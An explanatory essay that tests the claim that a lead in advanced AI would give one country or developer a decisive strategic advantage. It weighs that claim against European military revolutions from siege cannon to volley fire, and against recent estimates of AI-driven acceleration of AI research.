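# Will advanced AI confer a decisive strategic advantage? The evidence of past military revolutions

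## What a decisive strategic advantage and a military revolution are

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning, now the usual one, in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether the first project to build a machine that could outthink people would gain such an advantage. Nobody has yet dominated the whole world, so evidence has to come from smaller precedents, above all the periods when one side in a war had weapons or methods that the other lacked.

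Many of the historical examples come from Europe between about 1400 and 1800, and historians have argued about their significance since the 1950s. They use the term "military revolution" for a set of changes in early modern warfare that, in the boldest interpretation, transformed armies, states and Europe's place in the world. If a few inventions enabled a small and fairly poor part of Eurasia to dominate the oceans, it seems more plausible that AI could do something similar for one country. The analogy between gunpowder and AI is much weaker if they didn't.

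### Battles, wars and domination

The Hundred Years' War between England and France (1337–1453) shows how far military success can be from domination. At Crécy in 1346, the English, fighting on foot with longbows and lances, destroyed a French force about three times as large. But the war went on for another century, and England lost it. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers 1993) describes how French siege guns could by then break fortresses in a couple of weeks that had once held out for months. France, in turn, had beaten only one rival. Its neighbor Burgundy had powerful artillery of its own and added a standing army in the early 1470s.

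Being the strongest of several powers is also not enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Around 1300 France could field large numbers of armoured horsemen, who had the best reputation in Europe, but they did not let it dictate to its neighbours. Rogers finds it unsurprising that France's neighbours and enemies, the Flemings, the Swiss and the English, worked out how to beat such horsemen on foot.

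Domination also differs from the power to destroy. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopedia entry, says that a state able to threaten its enemies with ruin may still not dominate them, because domination may require safety from every existing or future attack. The entry also treats the advantage as relative to its time, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

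A decisive strategic advantage also requires a single party to hold the lead. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, notes that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled different copies. KatjaGrace considers this the usual outcome for new technologies.

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might never turn it into permanent control. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes such control as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Historians can test for lasting control by looking for those two powers in a single province or an empire as well as in the whole world.

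### Roberts's thesis

Michael Roberts, a historian of Sweden, popularized the idea of a military revolution with an inaugural lecture at Queen's University Belfast in January 1955. He dated the revolution to 1560–1660 and gave it four parts, which the historian Geoffrey Parker later set out and tested in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660* (1976). The first was a change in tactics. Infantry stopped fighting in enormous squares of pikemen and formed lines of small, uniform units that fired together. Cavalry stopped trotting up to the enemy, shooting and trotting back, and charged with sabres instead. These tactics required soldiers to move in unison, which took costly drill. A ruler who had paid to train soldiers could not sensibly send them home when the campaign ended, so the new tactics led to standing armies. Roberts credited the Dutch commander Maurice of Nassau with the first of these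 reforms.

The other parts were strategy, army size and the effect on society. Steadier troops let a commander run several armies at once and seek decisive battles, as King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden did in Germany. Armies grew, tenfold in some states. Bigger armies did more damage, cost more and needed more officials to supply them. Black's *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?* summarizes Roberts's view that modern war made the modern state both possible and necessary.

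The causal order is less certain than the list suggests. In 1976 Parker presented Roberts as arguing that ambitious strategy demanded larger armies. In *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, Parker (2022) describes the larger armies as coming first and forcing commanders to adopt a new strategy. Each could have contributed to the other, but then it is hard to say that a change in tactics started the whole process.

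Parker first objected to Roberts's starting date and to the armies he credited. Several Italian states kept professional standing armies in the fifteenth century. The Spanish army, which Roberts had contrasted with the Dutch as old-fashioned, already fought in small companies of 120 to 150 men, had musketeers in every company from the 1550s and trained its recruits in garrisons for a year or two before sending them to the front. Parker still accepted the basic thesis but disputed how much of the revolution began with the Dutch and the Swedes.

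### Parker's four assertions

Parker's own version appeared in 1988 as *The Military Revolution*, and it reached well beyond Europe. Parker restates its four assertions as follows:

1. Innovations on land and sea in western Europe combined to create a new way of fighting.
2. Many of them had medieval antecedents and parallels outside Europe, but the scale of the change in Europe was unique.
3. Their combined effect far exceeded the sum of the parts, because each protagonist kept responding to the others' challenges.
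4. The outcome tipped the balance of power between the West and the rest of the world.

The last assertion matters most. In 1500 the states of western Europe claimed less than a tenth of the world's habitable land. By 1775 they claimed just over a third, and they dominated the oceans. But states can claim much more land than they control, and these states spent much of the period fighting one another. If Parker is right on every point, Europe as a group gained a great advantage over other peoples, but no single European state gained a decisive one over its rivals.

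Parker now dates four developments in land warfare. Artillery that could smash down walls emerged in the 1430s, after long experiment. Fortresses that could withstand it followed in the 1520s, with low, thick walls and angled gun platforms. (Older books call this design the "trace italienne", a phrase that Parker now thinks he introduced by mistake.) Field armies grew larger in the 1540s, and musketeers began firing in volleys, supported by field guns, in the 1590s.

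Volley fire made up for the musket's slow reloading. Count Willem Lodewijk of Nassau proposed it, with a diagram, in a letter to his cousin Maurice in December 1594. The front rank would fire together and march to the back to reload while the second rank fired, then the third, and so on, so that the first rank was ready again before the last had fired. Parker argues that all four developments came together at Lützen in Saxony on 16 November 1632, where some 40,000 men fought and both sides drew up their musketeers in ranks.

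Archaeologists have analysed 47 skeletons from a mass grave on the Lützen battlefield. Almost half had wounds to the skull, face or jaw, many of them from bullets. Parker concedes that these are only 47 of more than 6,000 dead, and relies on eyewitness accounts for the rest. He now rates volley fire more highly than he did in 1976, when he judged that it had limited practical value until soldiers had a more accurate musket that they could reload quickly.

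### Was it a revolution?

Critics have disputed both the start and end dates. Black (1991), in *A Military Revolution?*, doubted that a revolution took place between 1560 and 1660 and thought the label fitted the following hundred years better.

Medievalists see a more gradual change. Ayton and Price, in *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective*, trace the rise of infantry to the fourteenth century and note that western armies had gunpowder weapons before 1350. Siege guns had a clear advantage over fortifications only from about 1450 to about 1530, after which long sieges returned and campaigns looked much as they had in the Middle Ages. Ayton and Price find the real break in the size of armies. Few English field armies of the later Middle Ages exceeded 10,000 men, and the permanent French army of the late fifteenth century had 20,000 to 25,000. Spain supported an estimated 200,000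 in the 1590s and France perhaps 400,000 a century later, though they advise some scepticism about all such figures. They question whether "revolution" is a useful word for a process that may have run from the early fourteenth century to the end of the eighteenth.

Rogers answers by dividing the process into several revolutions, each a single, rapid reversal of the state of affairs within at most a human lifetime. Infantry overturned the dominance of armoured horsemen in the fourteenth century. Around the 1420s and 1430s, artillery overturned the defender's dominance in sieges. The new fortresses then restored the defender's position, and the drill, bureaucracy and big armies that Roberts described came last. Rogers borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge to describe this pattern, in which long periods of stability give way to short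 bursts of change. Cannon fit the pattern well, since armies used them for a century before they transformed siege warfare.

Rogers warned that treating five centuries as one Military Revolution may impose an artificial unity on separate developments. The difference matters greatly for decisive advantage. A single revolution looks like one long accumulation of Western power. If there was instead a series of revolutions, each an attempt to undo an imbalance left by the last, then leads were temporary, and responses to them drove much of the change.

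Others would drop the idea altogether. In 2019 the historian Scott Taylor declared the thesis dead, arguing that Parker had underrated non-European armies, and credited recent books by Tonio Andrade and J. C. Sharman with finally discrediting it. Stephen Morillo, writing in Black's *Global Military Transformations* (2023), suspects that the thesis became important to historians because its claims were so broad, and adds that such importance "is no guarantee of historical accuracy".

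Parker makes some concessions in his 2022 reply. He adopts Rogers's punctuated equilibrium, and he accepts evidence that Ottoman troops were firing muskets by ranks in the 1590s and that a Chinese manual of the 1630s illustrated the same technique. He denies that this matters to his claim, because the Ottoman and Chinese methods did not lead to the killing at Lützen, and Willem Lodewijk's did. That is a fair answer about where European practice came from, but it does little to support the fourth assertion. If the Ottomans had volley fire at about the same time as the Dutch, volley fire can hardly explain a European advantage over the Ottomans. Parker's case for the rise of the West has to rest on the whole package, including heavy artillery, artillery fortresses, sailing warships and the ability to combine them.

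### Four questions for every case

The dispute suggests several questions to ask about any new weapon, whatever historians call the period: how large the lead was, how long it lasted, what countered it, which institutions could exploit it, and whether it led to lasting control.

Gustavus Adolphus is a good test case. Volley fire helped the Swedish king win at Breitenfeld in September 1631. The enemy had copied the technique by the battle of Lützen, fourteen months later, where Gustavus died. Measured from Breitenfeld, the lead was very short, but the technique was already nearly forty years old, so the length of the lead depends on the starting date. Few rulers had the resources to use it as he did. Parker describes a fleet that carried and supplied the army across the Baltic, toll revenue from captured ports, a chain of fortified depots, and about 100,000 men campaigning elsewhere under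 the same plan. Yet in 1634 Spanish infantry of the supposedly outdated kind routed the Swedish army at Nördlingen. Sweden had become a great power in Germany but was never able to remove the threats to its position.

### What a few cases can show

A small set of cases is good for testing sweeping claims. A single clear counterexample is enough to refute the view that a large technological lead always brings domination, or the view that it never does. Cases can also show mechanisms, such as imitation or the cost of maintaining an army, but a few cases can't supply a reliable probability. Even if each of six innovations had a 39 per cent chance of giving its owner lasting domination, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did. The real cases are also not independent, since bastioned fortresses were built in response to cannon.

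Famous victories make matters worse, because people remember them for their outcome. At Courtrai in 1302, Flemish townsmen on foot slaughtered the French cavalry, but Rogers points out that swampy ground had trapped the horses, and that the French beat the Flemings on other terrain in 1304 and again in 1328. Someone who read only about Courtrai would wrongly conclude that the age of the knight ended that day. The same bias affects which regions historians study. Black, in *European Warfare 1494-1660 and the Military Revolution*, worries that the concept of a military revolution leads historians to focus on Spain, Sweden, Italy and the Low Countries and neglect the British Isles and eastern Europe, where warfare developed differently. Looking for defeats, and for places where a new weapon arrived and little changed, partly corrects the bias.

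Cause and effect are hard to separate even in a well-documented case. Black's *A Military Revolution?* argues that it makes more sense to see military strength as a result of domestic stability than to credit better armies with making states stronger and more orderly. If that is right, some of the success that writers attribute to new weapons was due to governments that could already afford them.

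Applying these cases to AI assumes that whatever limited earlier leads would also limit this one. Rivals had time to copy volley fire because Gustavus could not win the war in fourteen months. If AI improved fast enough, rivals might not have that time.

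## The argument that advanced AI would give one side lasting dominance

Some writers expect AI to break the historical pattern because it could improve faster than rivals can respond. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine". Its argument has five steps:

1. One developer or country leads its nearest rival by some months.
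2. AI takes over the work of AI research, and the gap in capability widens.
3. The leader converts its capability into weapons, cyber power or industrial output.
4. The leader acts before its rivals catch up.
5. The result becomes permanent.

All five steps have to hold. If each is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about one in three.

Few writers defend every step of the argument. Bostrom argued that the first project to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be able to take over the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and comes closest to defending every step. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on how AI could speed up research. In Forethought's *Could one country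 outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether a leading country could come to dominate through economic growth alone.

### What a six-month lead is worth

If the capability of the best AI doubles every *d* months, and a follower reaches each level *t* months after the leader, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(t/d). With a six-month lag, the leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

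| Capability doubles every | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

Gustavus Adolphus's enemies copied his volley fire within fourteen months of Breitenfeld. With the same delay in AI, the leader would be 5 times as capable as the follower if capability doubled every six months, and more than 16,000 times as capable if it doubled every month.

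The formula assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower can instead steal or reproduce any advance within three months, its lag never exceeds three months, and with monthly doubling the leader's advantage drops from a factor of 64 to a factor of 8. But copying protects the follower less if progress speeds up and copying doesn't. If capability doubled every two weeks or so, a three-month lag would again give the leader an advantage of about 64.

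Diminishing returns also shrink the advantage. If the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 50% longer than the one before, a follower who starts six months late is about ten times behind when it starts. By the leader's twenty-first month, the gap is less than a factor of two, although the follower is still six months behind. The advantage grows if doublings speed up instead. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader completes five doublings before the follower finishes its first.

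The advantage a lead gives also depends on what is doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse combine three annual trends: the computing power used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3, and improvements made after training contribute roughly another factor of 3. On these early 2025 estimates, the effective computing power behind the best models grows more than thirtyfold a year, or doubles about every two and a half months. A six-month lead would then mean about 5.5 times as much effective computing power.

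The 5.5-fold lead is in effective computing power, which is an input to AI capability. That input grew roughly ten-million-fold in the four years between OpenAI's barely coherent GPT-2 and its fluent GPT-4. Counted in doublings, a 5.5-fold lead equals only about a tenth of that growth.

### The intelligence explosion

If the doubling time stays constant, a fixed lag always leaves the follower behind by the same factor. The leader's advantage widens only if progress speeds up. The main reason to expect this is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so capability rises rapidly and each gain speeds up the next.

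MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive work. AI's growth has little effect on the total while AI does a small part of the world's research, but once its share rivals the human share, total research effort starts to grow at something like AI's rate. They think this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the historical pace, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come only three months after the Manhattan Project began.

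Aschenbrenner argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, so a lead of that length could be decisive. Some companies have told investors something similar. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

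The obvious objection is that researchers need more than ideas. They also need to test them, and AI experiments use scarce computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much this matters by working backwards from a doubling in the overall rate of progress:

- Capability depends on training compute (the computing power used to build a model) and on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for other causes of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
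- Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and progress varies with the square root of each, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that researchers need to be working about ten times as fast.

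In this model, speeding up researchers tenfold only doubles the pace of progress, which suggests that limited computing power is a major constraint. Cotra still finds the result alarming, because better AI would speed up the researchers again. An intelligence explosion would require each round of improvement to add more research power than the next round needs, and the model doesn't show whether this would happen.

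### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

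METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Its possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, though the unreleased models rule that out.

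METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR also says much of that evidence can be interpreted in more than one way.

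The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

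Measures of how much AI helps individual workers are much less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But if a researcher spent half their time writing code and half on work that AI could not speed up, instant code would only double their output. One commenter discussing an analysis by METR researcher Kwa wrote that easier coding let a team test more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

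The AI laboratory Google DeepMind also credits AI with some of its progress. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in an interview published on 29 November that self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of its new Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release, though he did not claim that AI could run the process alone. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI systems that help design, tune and debug their successors, and counts four Gemini 4 releases in the five weeks to 18 November.

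This is weaker evidence than METR's. A lab can release models more often without making faster progress, and even a lot of useful work by AI might only make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. METR also had measurements as well as an executive's judgement. Still, by November 2026 there was good evidence of a substantial speed-up at one leading developer, and AI was probably the main cause.

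If capability had been doubling every six months, a twofold speed-up would cut the doubling time to three months, and a six-month lead would amount to a factor of 4 in capability instead of 2. For the same lead to amount to a factor of 64, progress would have to speed up sixfold. The effect is larger if only one developer accelerates. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace in October 2025, a rival that was level with it then and continued at the old pace would have fallen a full year of old-pace progress behind by October 2026.

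### From capability to military power

Aschenbrenner expects a large lead in AI to bring superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks the advantage would be decisive even against a nuclear-armed state. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overpower the others as completely as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs.

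But a side with 64 times the research capability does not have 64 times the military power. Cotra's reasoning about experiments applies here. Suppose that progress on a new weapon depends equally on thinking and on physical work, such as building prototypes and running trials, and is proportional to the square root of each. If physical work stays the same, a 64-fold increase in thinking makes progress 8 times as fast. If thinking has only a quarter of the weight and physical work has the rest, progress is less than 3 times as fast. If a missile needs a year of flight tests that nothing can replace, its development will take at least a year, however much intelligence is available.

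Sceptics expect slower change mainly because of physical limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre for the view that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. Most weapons are closer to drugs in this respect, but cyberattacks are a likely exception because attackers can develop and test them largely on computers.

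Defenders of the argument answer that AI could also remove the bottlenecks by designing better chips and running automated factories. That may be true, but the first of those factories would have to be built with existing machines, which would give rivals time. Rivals also don't need to match the leader in everything. A much less capable follower may still find a cheap way to hide its forces or protect its networks, and Fearon argues that some countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence.

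A rival six months behind would also have a very strong AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking, could completely dominate the losers. They also note that if AI does not confer a decisive strategic advantage, the other nations "at least jointly" could resist the winner and might catch up in time. The leader therefore has to outmatch every coalition of followers, which is much harder than outmatching the strongest follower. If five rivals each had a quarter of the leader's usable strength and could combine it, they would be stronger than the leader.

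### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's version of the argument doesn't depend on war. Countries have recently grown at roughly exponential rates, and two countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, he argues, output could pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and the growth rate would rise. He models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so bigger economies grow faster.

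Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output and all the others together have 40 per cent, with no trade or copying between the two sides. By the time the leader's output has grown 16-fold, the others' output has grown less than threefold, and the leader's share has reached 90 per cent. The equation eventually gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe only a limited period.

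If the United States kept its present share of world output, about a quarter, while all other countries traded freely with one another, they would together form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow the rest. Davidson finds this plausible for the United States. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

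A growth model from the research organisation RAND gives much smaller numbers. Its simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could raise an economy's annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. If only the United States sustained this gain for twenty years, its economy would roughly double relative to the others, and its share of the world economy would rise from a quarter to about 40 per cent. That would make the country much stronger, but it would not meet Davidson's condition.

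Even a country with most of the world's output can't make everything it needs. Companies around the world carry out essential steps in manufacturing advanced chips, so no single country could make them alone without a large initial loss of output. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept this loss. If its economy were doubling every year, it would be set back less than two years even if output fell to a third.

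Davidson is most troubled by the objection that technology would diffuse to other countries. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century, and a leader that sells robots abroad can't easily stop buyers from reverse-engineering them. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, because most factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to block diffusion. He thinks this would most likely happen through a coalition that restricted authoritarian countries' access to AI chips.

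One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks this overrates diffusion, because people leak, spy and learn at a human pace. If the leader's economy were changing much faster than that, stolen designs would be out of date by the time rivals got them. In the lead-time calculation, too, copying with a three-month delay protected the follower only while progress was slow. The commenter thinks that with change that fast, even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe only months, could outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. That is a big assumption, because countries facing permanent irrelevance would have a strong reason to do both.

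A leader in AI could also claim resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would have an immense economic advantage. Davidson is unsure whether a modest lead on Earth would be enough to win most of these resources. If a modest lead were not enough, space could make existing dominance permanent but could not create it.

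### Would the leader use its advantage?

A country that could dominate its rivals might choose not to. Aschenbrenner proposes that, once it is clear the United States will win, it offer to stay out of the affairs of China and other adversaries and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them, in return for their accepting limits on the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that democracies could turn a lead in AI into a "durable advantage" and use it to spread their form of government.

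*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise is hard to believe. Countries often make promises credible by arranging to suffer if they break them, for example through damage to their reputation. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from a bad reputation, and voters might not punish their government for deceiving an enemy. An aggressive government could behave well until it had the advantage and then break its word. Even a sincere promise might not last, because a new leader may abandon it, and the prospect of overwhelming power may change the leader who made it.

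Patell and Guest think the United States could demonstrate restraint more easily if adversaries are uncertain, as they realistically would be. Adversaries may doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would want to destroy them. They may also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case promises of restraint would only have to hold until they catch up. There is a precedent, since at some points in the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

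Fear that a rival will gain lasting dominance could do harm even if such dominance is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use illustrative scores to describe how supporters of racing see the choice each country faces. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back than if both raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these scores because they leave out the dangers of racing, which include a preventive war by a country that expects to lose the race. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability as they count aircraft or missiles, so two rivals might both expect to win a war.

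Competition inside a country also makes restraint difficult. On 12 September 2026, while METR's staff were still working at his company, Anthropic, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports this appeal alongside METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its own models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei may have been sincere, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust an American promise would notice that his company was speeding up while he called for a slowdown.

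To make its position permanent, a leader would have to stop others from ever building comparable AI. Amadori and colleagues describe how it might shut down every other AI programme, by threats or by force. It would then have to keep watching for new ones, across the whole world and under every later government. Rapid AI progress helps a leader get ahead, but it would also make a single undetected programme more dangerous and the leader's dominance harder to maintain. Amadori and colleagues also question whether the winning state would remain stable at home.

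## Cannon and the fortresses built to resist them, 1430–1560

Siege cannon gave attackers in Europe an advantage for most of a century, far longer than Gustavus Adolphus's lead in volley fire. Several rulers used that advantage to conquer territory that they kept. Defenders eventually built fortresses that could resist cannon, but these cost so much that one republic ruined itself paying for them.

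### Why medieval walls failed

A medieval town wall had to keep out men with ladders and withstand stones from catapults. Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, explain that builders made walls tall and fairly thin because they thought it wasteful to use stone for thickness instead of height. Early cannon did not change this. Rogers recounts that when the English besieged Berwick in 1333, their guns knocked down houses and churches inside the town but did not shorten the siege. Rouen held out for nearly six months in 1418–19 against many large English bombards, the heaviest siege guns of the time, until its people began to starve.

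Guns became much more powerful between 1400 and 1430. Rogers thinks longer barrels were probably the main reason. In 1400 the barrel of a large bombard was 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide, and by 1430 it was at least 3 times as long, so the exploding powder pushed the ball over a greater distance. Doubling that distance would less than double the ball's energy, because the pressure falls as the gas expands.

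Longer barrels also let gunners fire faster, because they no longer had to seal each ball in place with wet mud and straw and wait for it to dry. Under the old method, one master gunner who managed three shots in a day had to make a pilgrimage from Metz to Rome, because people thought he was in league with the devil. Powder makers learned to mix powder wet and then dry it into grains, which burned much faster. Some gunners believed the new powder was three times as strong as the old. Cheaper iron and more experienced gunsmiths cut the price of cannon by about a third.

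The height of a medieval wall became a weakness against these guns. It gave gunners a large target, and once they had broken the lower part, the rest collapsed.

### France, Constantinople and Granada

The port of Harfleur in Normandy held out against the English for more than three months in 1440. Nine years later it surrendered to the French after a seventeen-day bombardment. A contemporary English document lists a hundred strongpoints that the French took in 1450 alone, including several that had earlier fallen only after long sieges.

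Rogers points out that Guienne, in the south-west, fell quickly in 1451 although its people strongly favoured the English, so popular support can't explain the French success there. But guns that could breach a town's walls did not make its people loyal, and the French had to conquer Guienne again in 1453.

Some historians deny that cannon shifted the balance towards attackers. Rogers answers them with contemporary accounts and the lengths of sieges, which are good evidence but not a controlled comparison. He argues that several sieges after 1424 were long because the places were exceptionally strong and the English artillery was weak. Harfleur fell faster in 1449 partly because it faced a better-equipped enemy. This still supports the view that good guns mattered, but suggests that having some cannon was not enough.

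On 29 May 1453 the Ottomans under Mehmed II broke through the walls of Constantinople and ended the Byzantine Empire. Mangini and Petroff credit the victory to a massive bombard designed by Orban, a Hungarian gunmaker. This probably overstates the gun's role, since the empire by then consisted of little more than the city, and the Ottoman army greatly outnumbered the defenders. Three years later Mehmed breached the walls of Belgrade with heavy guns, but the garrison and a relief army drove him off.

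In Spain, Ferdinand and Isabella brought almost 180 siege guns against the Muslim kingdom of Granada. Parker wrote in 1976 that the guns explained why the kingdom fell so easily. They certainly helped, but the war lasted ten years, from 1482 to 1492, which suggests the conquest was not easy.

Rogers argues that artillery favoured large states because small ones could rarely afford it. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on its artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and other traditional equipment. A ruler with a siege train could take a neighbour's towns, tax them and buy more guns.

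### Charles VIII in Italy

Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 to claim the kingdom of Naples. The Italian states already had plenty of artillery, but it was enormous and slow to move and fire. *The Munitions of the Republic* (Ansani 2017) describes three Milanese bombards that took a month to reach Genoa in 1464, at about two kilometres a day. At Otranto in 1480, heavy Neapolitan guns averaged seven shots a day.

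Charles's cannon weighed two to four tons, and horses pulled them on strong two- or four-wheeled carriages. Thick pins on the sides of the barrel let gunners aim a cannon without taking it off its carriage. The French also fired iron balls instead of stone ones. Iron is nearly three times as dense as stone, so an iron ball is about 30 per cent narrower than a stone ball of the same weight, and a gun with a narrower bore needs less metal.

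Charles entered Naples in February 1495, and its last castles surrendered within about three weeks. He had to besiege only five castles that resisted on the whole march, although the campaign looked like a triumph for the new guns. Ansani attributes his speed largely to shifting alliances, popular rebellions, loans from Milan and extreme violence. At Monte San Giovanni the French fired for eight hours, stormed the breach and left no survivors. The village of Solarolo surrendered after a single shot that missed.

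An article on the military history site Weapons and Warfare still defends the traditional view that the French artillery was revolutionary, arguing that its effect depended as much on speed and the threat of destruction as on actual damage. That seems fair, but threats work best against people who can't defend themselves. The new fortresses at Sarzana and Sarzanello were strong, with wide ditches and gun platforms, but their Florentine officers were short of money, food, soldiers and ammunition. Florence's ruler, Piero de' Medici, submitted to Charles before a full siege had tested the walls.

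Charles's success alarmed other powers, and in March 1495 Venice, Milan, the Pope, Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor formed a league against him. Milan had helped pay for his invasion only months earlier. Charles left troops in Naples, marched north with the rest and met the league's army at Fornovo in July. Heavy rain probably disabled many of his guns, and the French diplomat Philippe de Commines thought both sides' artillery together killed no more than ten men. Charles got home, but the troops he left behind had lost almost all of the kingdom by the end of 1496.

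The French came back but never dominated Italy for long. *Scholarly study of war in 16th century*, a Christian Science Monitor review of a book about Siena, describes some seventy years of intermittent warfare in which Spain's excellent infantry became a major obstacle to France.

### Copying the French guns

Italian states started copying the guns before the league met Charles in battle. In early 1495 Florence sent the gunmaker Francesco Telli to make drawings of some that Charles had left at Castrocaro. Telli had cast a French-style cannon by March, about half a year after the invasion began. Ferrara produced dozens of French-style guns that year, and Siena cast its first cannon in July.

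Hired experts made this possible. Florence invited a gunner from Picardy to work in its foundry, and Venice put production under Basilio della Scola, an engineer who had served in Charles's artillery train. Ansani's (2017) separate article on Italy's master gunmakers shows that these craftsmen spread new techniques as they moved, and that Italian states had policies for attracting them. It was much harder for a ruler to keep skilled gunmakers than to guard the cannon they made.

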